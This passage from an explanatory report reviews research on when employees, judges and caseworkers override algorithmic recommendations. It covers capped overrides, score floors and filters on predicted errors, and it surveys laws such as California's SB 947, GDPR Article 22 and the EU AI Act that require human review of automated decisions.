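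Sele and Chugunova's result probably applies best to reviewers who see only what the algorithm sees. Their participants had no private information and received no feedback. A large error often meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, which participants could not have known from what was on the screen. Reviewers with more information can do better. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2020 study of a child-welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the software displayed an incorrect risk score, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

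### Letting people adjust a recommendation slightly

People who distrust an algorithm may accept it if they have a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) gave 288 people the task that Sele and Chugunova later borrowed. Among those who had to choose between a model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32 percent chose the model. When people could adjust each of its predictions by up to ten points, 76 percent chose it. The size of the limit hardly mattered in a later experiment, where 71 percent of participants chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to ten points and 68 percent when they could adjust them by up to two. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47 percent chose it.

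A little control also made people more tolerant of errors. In another experiment, 818 people made ten predictions under a rule the researchers had assigned, learned how they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Thirty percent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to follow it exactly, compared with 12 percent of those who had been forced to follow it.

These gains came mainly from people using the model who would otherwise have ignored it. Their adjustments often made its predictions worse. In the first round of the experiment with 818 people, those who had to follow the model were more accurate than those who could change its predictions freely. A company whose staff can ignore the software may therefore gain a lot from letting them adjust its output slightly. If a company already requires staff to follow the software, it can't expect the same gain in accuracy from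 allowing adjustments, though staff might be less resentful and use fewer workarounds.

The kind of adjustment people can make also matters. In an experiment on ranking US states by airline passengers, some people could change 10 of the model's 20 predictions by any amount. They chose the model as often as people who could make only small changes to each prediction. But they did no better than people who couldn't adjust the model, partly because they made much larger changes than the group limited to small ones.

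These participants were all students or paid online volunteers with no expert knowledge of the task. Fildes and colleagues found that professional planners' large changes were their most useful, and a tight limit would have blocked them.

### Building overrides into the recommendation

If a company can predict when employees will override the software, it can change the recommendation in advance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tried this in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and overall this slowed packing.

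Sun and colleagues identified two reasons for the overrides. Sometimes a packer had a better solution, based on information the software lacked. In other cases the packer was unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. For example, the software may find an arrangement that just fits into a small box, but a packer who can't reproduce it will fetch a larger one.

The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages beforehand. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. For the targeted packages, the new software reduced the share moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and average packing time by 4.5 percent. The business school WashU Olin estimates in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) that the change could save Alibaba more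 than $2.6 million a year.

The faster packing is better evidence for the change than the lower override rate, because software can always reduce overrides by recommending what people were going to do anyway. The gain in speed suggests that the old instructions did not account for the time a person needs to fit items into a tight space. At Zara, by contrast, software that predicted managers' price cuts and recommended them in advance would have turned an old habit into company policy. Before a company adopts this remedy, it has to find out whether employees are correcting a flaw in the software or making a mistake.

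McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue more generally that recommendations should be designed around their effect on people's decisions. They point out that designers usually focus on predicting outcomes without modeling how people will respond. For example, if a reviewer handles easy cases well but overreacts to warnings, the best software might not warn her in those cases, even if it could do so accurately.

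### Feedback, explanations and training

Zara tried to change what its managers paid attention to. In 2011, it began showing them how much revenue they had earned so far, as a percentage of what their initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect on how often they followed the software's recommendations. In 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. After that, franchise managers' acceptance of the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers in countries where Zara runs its own stores.

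Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the revenue figure meant little to managers until they could compare it with something. A manager who reads that she has earned 43 percent can't tell whether that is good, but she can if she also sees that she had earned 39 percent at the same point last year.

Zara did not randomise the change. Managers in both kinds of country saw it at the same time, and those in own-store countries had helped design it, so the comparison isolates its effect less well than an experiment would. Compliance rose by 15 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by 5 among the most compliant quarter. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Still, Zara raised acceptance considerably while managers kept the power to override.

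Feedback can also reduce trust, as it did when Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw how each of the model's predictions had turned out. The results may differ because their feedback highlighted the model's errors one at a time, whereas Zara's highlighted the goal that the software and the manager shared. To build justified trust, a company might do better to show employees how their overrides have performed over several months than to report every mistake the system makes.

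In the pharmacy study's laboratory experiments, repeated decisions and immediate feedback appeared to reduce overpricing. In the stores, experienced managers also overpriced less often. These findings suggest that training would help if it let people practise and see the results, but they don't show how much.

There is less evidence on explanations. Zara's 2012 change made the software's goal easier to understand but didn't show managers why the software recommended a particular price. Sele and Chugunova warn that if software uses more facts than a person can take in, showing all of them might overwhelm the reviewer. A short explanation could still help an employee choose which recommendations to change. If the software displays its forecast of normal traffic for tomorrow, an employee who knows about roadworks can see at once that the forecast is wrong.

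### What is known with newer systems

Most of these experiments used simple statistical models, so people may respond differently to today's AI. Even Lee and colleagues' 2026 study used decision-tree models trained on applications from 2019 to 2021. Admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied each score.

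The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. Among these, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one point, but only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so the true effect could still be as large as a quarter of an applicant's usual chance.

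The officers clearly did not defer to the score the way RisCanvi's users seem to. They may have largely ignored it, or they may have used it but discounted small differences, and the experiment doesn't show which. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants found the recommendation already filled in and had to act to change it. This difference may partly explain the contrast, but the studies also differed in who took part and what they had to decide.

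Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to study what happens as AI improves. In the model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. If she judges the AI correctly, a better system always raises their joint performance, because she can safely spend less time on each project and complete more of them. But if she overrates the AI, she puts in too little effort, and over some range a better system can lower their joint performance.

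A simplified example shows how this could happen with overrides. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 decisions, and a reviewer who checks every decision catches six, leaving four. A better system makes only five errors, but the reviewer now trusts it so much that she checks only one decision in ten. If she still catches 60% of the errors in the decisions she checks, she will catch 0.3 errors on average, leaving 4.7, which is more than got through with the worse system.

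Workers who underrate the AI still benefit as it improves, but more slowly, because they keep doing work it no longer needs from them. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe in which 54 percent of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous month. We can't tell from this figure how many were right to do so. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people largely followed biased hiring recommendations from simulated AI, which suggests that others trust such systems too much.

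Qi and Wang examine two remedies. One is to charge workers part of the cost of using the AI, which leads them to put more effort into each project but can put them off using the AI if it is expensive. The other is to correct workers' beliefs about what the AI can do. In their model, this is especially valuable when workers overrate the AI. When they underrate it, correcting them does not always raise profit, because the company pays for the AI on every project and may benefit from workers who do fewer projects with more care. Workers' beliefs also need regular updating if the company replaces its software every few months, because they have to relearn when to trust each new version.

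## The case for limiting overrides instead of removing them

A company can try to improve employees' judgement through feedback and training, or it can accept that judgement as it is and restrict only the overrides that tend to go wrong. Supporters of the second approach think the average effect of overrides is a poor guide to policy because it can combine many useless overrides with a few very valuable ones, as in the worked example of confident and hesitant overrides.

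Economists have worked out what kind of restriction could stop mostly bad overrides, and a few field studies have tested whether anyone can recognise a good override before its outcome is known.

### A floor on the average score

Hoffman and colleagues compared full discretion in hiring with none. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, looked for the best policy in between. In the model, a company has to hire a fixed share of a large pool of applicants and sees everyone's test score. As in Hoffman and colleagues' model, the manager has private information about the applicants but is biased. The company can't pay her for good hires or check her reasons, so it can only restrict whom she may hire.

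At each score, the manager will hire the applicants she likes best. The company can't tell whether she likes someone for his ability or his sense of humor, but it can decide how many people she hires at each score. If the last applicant she hires at a score of 40 is usually worse than the next one she would hire at 60, the company would gain by moving a place from the lower score to the higher one. It should keep moving places this way until the last person hired is equally good at every score.

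Under certain assumptions, one simple rule achieves this. The manager may hire anyone she wants as long as the average score of her hires stays at or above a floor. If the floor is 60, she has to balance someone who scored 40 with someone who scored 80, or with two people who scored 70. The further a hire falls below the floor, the more she has to make up for it with other hires. Under a cap on the number of exceptions, a score of 59 would count the same as a score of 30.

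The right height for the floor depends on why the manager departs from the test. Among applicants with the same score, her opinions vary partly because she knows something about their quality and partly because she is biased. Let G be the variance that comes from genuine information and B the variance that comes from bias. Frankel's formulas imply that the share of applicants she hires should rise with the test score

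1 + B/G

times as steeply as it would if she chose freely. If she has no bias, this factor is one and the company should leave her alone. If she has no information, it is infinite and the company should hire strictly by score.

Suppose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the company hires half of all applicants, and bias and information contribute equally, so the factor is two. If the manager chose freely, she might hire 69 percent of the people who scored 60 and 31 percent of those who scored 40. The company would want those shares to be 84 percent and 16 percent. The average score of her hires would be 53.6 if she chose freely and 58 if the company banned exceptions. The best floor on that average would be about 55.6.

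A company rarely knows exactly how biased or well informed its managers are. Frankel finds that if it is unsure only about their bias, it should fix the average score and allow no further leeway. If it is unsure how much they know, setting a minimum average that some managers exceed can be better, because a manager with little information will rely on the test anyway. But this assumes that she knows how little information she has, and an overconfident manager would override the test until the average fell to the minimum.

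The result also assumes bell-shaped distributions and a bias unrelated to the test score, but it doesn't require a huge number of applicants. In simulations where the company hired a third of 12 to 96 applicants, a floor achieved a large share of the theoretical maximum and did better than separate quotas for different score bands.

### Overrides as a budget

Frankel's manager sees all applicants at once, but an underwriter or store manager usually must decide one case before seeing the next. *Budgeting Discretion* models this second situation with an employee who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In each period, she sees how much an override would gain and decides whether to use one or save it.

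Let V(t, k) be the total she can expect to achieve with t periods and k overrides left. She should override if the gain is at least

V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1),

which is what the override would be worth to her later. With two cases to go and one override left, this is simply the average gain she can expect from the second case.

The best way to use a limited budget of overrides depends on how the gains are distributed. In one invented office, an override would gain 4 in half of all cases and nothing in the rest. In another, it would gain 1 in 40 percent of cases, 16 in 10 percent and nothing in the rest. The average gain is 2 in both offices, so an employee with one override and two cases left should use it on the first case only if the gain is more than 2. That happens half the time in the first office but only 10 percent of the time in the second, where she should pass up a gain of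 1.

If every gain were a hundred times as large, neither employee would behave differently, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. The paper proves this for a broad class of distributions. A company therefore can't conclude from an unused allowance that little is at stake, because the employee may be waiting for a rare but serious case.

The paper's data come from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. They had no algorithm and no formal limit on their discretion. The researchers inferred the caseworkers' usual rule with a short decision tree based on 34 household characteristics, and counted any placement that broke that rule as an override.

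When more people had left transitional housing the week before, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the rule recommended transitional housing. An additional 4.4 departures, or one standard deviation, was associated with 19 percent lower odds of such a downgrade and 10 percent higher odds of an upgrade, though the second result is only weakly significant. Caseworkers also overrode the rule more often on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more often in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months.

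These patterns are consistent with people rationing their overrides, but there are other plausible explanations. For example, households that wait over the weekend may be in more unusual situations by Monday. The researchers couldn't observe how much a household gained from an override, so we can't tell from the study whether caseworkers saved their overrides for the right households. A cap depends on people being able to choose the right cases to override, which Sele and Chugunova's participants couldn't do.

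### Predicting bad overrides at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tried to recognise bad overrides in advance. Its software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount, and an algorithm chooses the discount that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can override the algorithm by setting a lower price. During the period studied, their overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

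These managers can spot a trend before it shows up in the sales data, but they set the same discount in every country. A manager who cuts the price of boots because they are selling badly in Spain also cuts it in Sweden, where they may be selling well.

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked the overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, a measure based on Zalando's existing tools. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. Their first experiment covered only the lower-ranked half of overrides, on 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Zalando blocked every override in its treatment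 group.

The table shows what happened to products with an override when Zalando blocked it. Standard errors are in brackets, in percentage points.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-ranked half only | −65% (2) | −60% (2) | +237% (30) |
| Second experiment, all | −39% (3) | −38% (4) | −13% (9) |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | −27% (4) | −21% (4) | +11% (10) |
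| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | −50% (4) | −51% (5) | −32% (11) |

In the second experiment, blocking all overrides had no clear effect on profit. But blocking the higher-ranked half clearly reduced profit, while blocking the lower-ranked half may have raised it slightly. These two effects differ by 43 percentage points. Huelden and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, but it is nearly three times its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent. Someone who looked only at the overall result could have concluded that overrides hardly mattered.

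The size of Zalando's gain from blocking only the lower-ranked half is less certain. The first experiment suggests an enormous gain and the second a small one that could be zero, although both concern the same part of the ranking. The 237 percent partly reflects a low starting point, since some products in the first experiment were losing money on average. Both experiments were also short. A discount clears stock that Zalando might otherwise have to sell even more cheaply at the end of the season, and a two-week trial misses most of that benefit.

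Another important limitation of the ranking is that it relies on the software's own forecast. The software can forecast a higher margin at the manager's price than at its own, because safety limits prevent it from changing a price too much in one week. Huelden and colleagues think managers did best when they went beyond these limits and the forecast supported them. But if a manager knows about a trend missing from the forecast, the software will underestimate the margin at her price, and a filter based on the forecast may block one of her best overrides.

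### Judges who beat the algorithm

A company could also try to identify the people who make good overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) studied this among bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A simple scoring tool rated each defendant's risk of missing a hearing and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and then recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule the recommendation. Defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random.

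A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 18 percent of those released miss a hearing or get arrested again. If the algorithm would have released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores, and only 15 percent of that group would have missed a hearing or been arrested again, the judge's overrides increased misconduct. The researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by extrapolating from the results of more lenient judges.

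By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. But the remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm.

These judges would have been hard to identify from their personnel files. They resembled the others in age and other demographic traits, political affiliation and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A company policy of taking discretion away from people who override often would not have singled out the weaker judges.

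The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the scoring tool didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were adding useful information. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which means that what they added was mostly noise. For example, after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges became much more likely to jail other defendants with low scores.

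In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances when they set bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. This suggests that a court could train judges to look for more useful facts. But the study had only 62 judges, with about six in the better group, so their habits may not be typical of good judges elsewhere.

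A court could also restrict discretion by type of case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 percent of judges in another set of bail data made systematic mistakes. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. When the algorithm made every decision, the result depended on how one weighed jailing people against the risk of misconduct.

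### Catching wrong scores

Employees can also be good at recognising a particular kind of error. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each report of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool uses administrative records to predict whether a child will end up in care or be the subject of another report. The staff then decide whether to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had made the tool display wrong scores, mainly because database queries had mistakenly returned zeros.

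The fault in the tool gave researchers a rare chance to compare the score staff saw with the score they should have seen. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova extended the 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues and confirmed that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores. In particular, staff tended to investigate children whose risk the tool had understated. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history.

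Many of the errors were mild, so staff may have had little trouble with them. The study also measures whether staff departed from wrong scores, and an override did not necessarily leave the child better off.

### From public decisions to companies

Bail decisions are unusually easy to evaluate because only the risk of misconduct counts. But a store manager may care about waste, shortages, her staff's workload and a regular customer who wants a particular brand. If a company measures only one of these, it may mistake a good manager for a bad one.

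The 10 percent figure almost certainly doesn't carry over to companies, because it depends on the quality of the algorithm, the information available to the judges and how much they learn from their mistakes. Companies can still learn from the study that people with similar records and similar override rates can differ greatly in how good their overrides are.

Public officials also face pressures that most employees don't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. But employees may react similarly to a performance review. More scrutiny could make them follow the software more closely without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

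Blame for a bad result probably matters to both judges and employees. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results suggest that the recommendation changed the consequences a judge faced for a decision, apart from any information it gave. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation is more open to blame if the release goes badly. If employees feel the same way, a company could reduce overrides without a formal limit by making its recommendations more explicit. But that would discourage cautious employees more than overconfident ones, and the cautious employees' overrides may not be the harmful ones.

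### Choosing a limit

The main kinds of limit differ in what a company has to know to use them.

| Limit | What it needs to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of overrides | Employees who can tell their best overrides from the rest | Runs out when many cases go wrong at once |
| Floor on the average score | Many similar decisions, each with a reliable score | Hard to apply to one-off decisions |
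| Approval by a superior | A superior with time and information about the case | Discourages employees from asking |
| Blocking predicted errors | A forecast of how both choices would turn out | Blocks overrides based on facts the forecast lacks |
| Discretion for proven staff | Comparable cases and many recorded outcomes per person | Can mistake luck for skill |
| Discretion for new products | A clear point at which a product stops being new | Misses exceptions among older products |

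A cap is the easiest limit to introduce because the company can leave employees to judge which overrides are good. A filter takes that judgement away from them, but it doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose employees make 100 overrides, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong, and each right override helps as much as each wrong one hurts. A filter that blocks 70 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones would leave 32 right and 18 wrong. Overrides would go from a net loss of 20 to a net gain of 14.

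Requiring a superior to approve overrides can be the best choice when cases are few and important, but its value depends on what the superior checks. Zalando's pricing managers already had to approve category managers' overrides, but they did so in batches that could contain thousands of products and checked only whether the overall discount suited the country. That check protects a budget but can't catch individual bad prices. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the reports with the highest predicted risk of a child going into care. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff had a slight tendency to accept wrong scores in those cases, which suggests that the approval requirement may have discouraged some justified overrides.

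A company that wants to give proven staff more discretion has to look at more than their results. Frankel shows that, in the model, the average test score of a manager's past hires and how well they turned out are enough to set her limit. If two managers' hires perform equally well but one manager's hires had lower scores, that manager must have found good people whom the test underrated. She should get more discretion than her colleague, who could have achieved the same results by relying more on the test.

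Limiting overrides by product is crude but easy to apply. Since overrides helped growth-stage car parts and hurt older ones, a parts retailer could allow them for new parts and require staff to follow its tool for the rest. It would only need to know how long each part has been on sale. A company can also combine limits, for example by letting everyone override on new products but only proven staff on older ones.

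### Hoarding, luck and new situations

A cap can lead employees to save overrides they ought to use. Suppose a store manager gets ten a month and uses only three in the first three weeks because she is worried about a surprise. If none comes, she has let several mistakes through for nothing, and in the last week she may use the other seven on trivial changes. Saving overrides is sometimes rational, though. In *Budgeting Discretion*, waiting is the best strategy when a few cases matter far more than the others, and the value of saving an override falls as the deadline approaches. The company could reduce the problem by letting employees carry unused overrides into the next month.

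Employees may also use overrides they don't need, because a department that uses only half its allowance has reason to fear that the company will halve it. Frankel's model has a similar problem. When a manager hires people with scores well above the floor, the company will be tempted to require even higher scores. If she expects that, she will change whom she hires, so the company does better by promising not to tighten the rule later and keeping that promise.

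A cap on overrides works worst when many decisions go wrong for the same reason. If a flood closes the roads around a town, a store manager with two overrides per delivery can correct the orders for two products, while the system orders hundreds of others that nobody can come in to buy. Any cap therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and somebody has to decide what counts as one.

Rewarding past success has a different weakness. Suppose 60 employees each make 50 overrides, and each override has an even chance of being right. About six of the employees will be right at least 60 percent of the time by luck alone. If a company gave those six more discretion, they would do no better than anyone else the following year. With 500 overrides each, it would be very unlikely that any of the 60 employees would reach 60 percent by luck.

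Angelova and colleagues allowed for such chance variation when they estimated that 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. A company can check for it by picking the employees who did best in one half of their records and seeing whether they also did well in the other half. But many employees make too few important overrides for this check, and some results take years to arrive. Employees who know that the company tracks their results may also avoid risky overrides that would be worth making.

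However, filters work best when the future resembles the past. A model trained on old overrides learns which kinds used to fail. If employees in a stable market have often cut prices for no good reason, the model will learn to block price cuts, and it will keep blocking them when the market weakens. At Zillow in the summer of 2021, such a filter might have rejected many of the analysts' objections just as they were becoming correct. Zalando's filter wasn't trained on old overrides, but its demand forecast still depends on past sales.

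A filter can also have the same fault that an employee is trying to correct. If Allegheny County had blocked overrides that looked wrong according to its records, the mistaken zeros would have distorted the filter as well as the score. A company can guard against this by basing the filter on separate data, if it has any.

A company that filters overrides can also let a random tenth of the rejected ones go ahead, to check whether the filter is still right. This check is slow when results take months, so the company should also ask employees what they have seen if rejected attempts jump from 50 a week to 500.

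## What the law requires of human review

A company may legally remove human override from most of its automated decisions. The law mainly restricts this when a decision deprives somebody of a job, a loan or something similarly important.

### Dismissals at Amazon

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency for workplace rights, about a warehouse worker who had complained about his dismissal. She said Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) made the letter public in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that over about 13 months Amazon dismissed some 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse, roughly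 10 percent of the workforce, for inefficiency.

The system also recorded "time off task", such as long gaps between package scans. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* adds that managers asked workers about their absences every day and could stop a warning if they accepted the explanation. But after several warnings, the system automatically fired the worker, according to the lawyer.

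Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. It told KUOW that its outside lawyer had made a mistake and that it was trying to correct the record with the labour board. It gave a fuller account in Business Insider's *Amazon's warehouse-worker tracking system can automatically pick people to fire* (2019), saying that the software produced warnings and termination paperwork by itself, but a supervisor had to agree to each dismissal. The worker could then appeal to a group of colleagues or to the site's general manager.

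In both accounts, the software picked the workers and prepared the paperwork. The accounts differ on whether a supervisor had to agree, but what the supervisor checked matters just as much. Three hundred dismissals in 13 months is about one per working day, so somebody could have spent an hour on each. Amazon has not published how often supervisors refused, so we can't tell whether they reviewed the cases or just signed the forms. Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, and no general rule required Amazon to have a person check the software's work.

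### California's SB 947

California will require such a check from 1 July 2027 under SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, as Kobie (2026) reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier because it required notification for even the most harmless tools.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a simplified output, such as a score, to assist or replace human discretion. An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision.

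The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose software flags a packer who has missed her target for three weeks. If the software dismisses her with no one involved, the employer has relied solely on the system. If a manager signs the dismissal because of the flag, the employer has probably relied primarily on the system. But if the manager was already concerned about damaged parcels and treats the missed targets as one fact among several, the employer may not have to corroborate anything.

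Employers therefore have a reason to describe their decisions in the third way. The law makes this harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer will need a record of what the manager considered besides the system's output.

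The reviewer may corroborate the output with the data behind it or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. The employer may still act on other evidence.

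Letting reviewers check the output against the system's own data is a weakness, because they can do so without testing the system's conclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who only counts the incidents in the system's log will get the same total as the software, and would have to watch the video, which is also part of the system's data, to see the other car.

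The version of the bill that the committee analysed in June 2026 required an independent investigation, protected independent contractors, and covered deactivation, which means shutting a worker out of an app. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the amendments, shows that legislators later replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed deactivation from the summary of the main duties. Under the amended version, employees can ask for a description of the data about them instead of a copy of the last 12 months' data.

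Legislators also removed a provision that let workers sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If each of 300 dismissals counted as one violation, the penalties would total $150,000, which is not much for a company of Amazon's size. But the commissioner and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and court orders.

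SB 947 would not stop Amazon from enforcing its staffing software's decisions in California. The bill's review requirement covers only discipline and dismissal, not hiring, schedules or moving a worker to another area. But Amazon's planners also wanted to track managers' overrides of the software more closely. If Amazon disciplined a manager primarily because software had flagged her overrides, the bill would require a person to corroborate that decision.

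### Credit scores and the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main rule on automated decisions, applies to employment and other areas. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

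A bank that meets the contract exception can therefore reject loan applications automatically, without letting its underwriters intervene first. But it must have someone who can reconsider a rejection if the applicant asks.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve everything the software proposes. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

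The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and it argued that the bank using this score made the lending decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if the bank has an underwriter. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring test from an outside vendor if employers nearly always reject applicants with low scores, though the ruling concerned only credit.

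In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law, including one that would make the contract exception easier to use. The AI part of that package, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act and two other regulations but not the GDPR.

### The AI Act, platform work and the UK

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an override. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Employers and lenders that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. A system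 that enforced its decisions with no way for anyone to intervene would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools for recruitment, managing workers and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. Article 14 does not yet apply to them because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

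The EU's Platform Work Directive has stricter rules for companies such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer review requests within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The directive does not cover ordinary warehouses or the kind of work done at naviHealth, where staff reportedly risked their jobs if they departed from a prediction.

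The UK loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and generally allows significant automated decisions with safeguards. A company must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone should not count.

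### Which decisions the rules cover

The table shows how the California and EU rules would apply to decisions like those in the studies if software made each decision and nobody reviewed it.

| Decision | SB 947 requires review | GDPR Article 22 applies | AI Act Article 14 will apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering ready-made meals | No | No | No |
| Setting a shirt's clearance price | No | No | No |
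| Moving warehouse staff to match package volume | No | Usually not | Probably not |
| Assigning tasks by workers' individual traits | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Rejecting a job applicant | No | Usually | Yes |
| Refusing a consumer loan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissing an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A supermarket can stop its staff from changing orders because an order for ready-made meals is not a decision about a person. A shirt's clearance price affects customers, but it is the same for all of them and has little effect on anyone's life. The rules can apply when a price is based on an assessment of an individual. For example, the AI Act treats pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, and the interest rate on a loan may depend on a credit score that the rules cover.

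Staffing software is harder to classify. It counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it chooses workers by their past performance or physical traits, but probably not if it only moves four people from sorting to loading because of package volumes. If Amazon answered its managers' complaints by adding data on how well each worker does a job, it would also bring the software under Article 14 in Europe.

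### Green's case against relying on reviewers

These laws rest on the assumption that a reviewer will catch at least some of the mistakes that matter. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that legislators have rarely tested this assumption. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" involvement.

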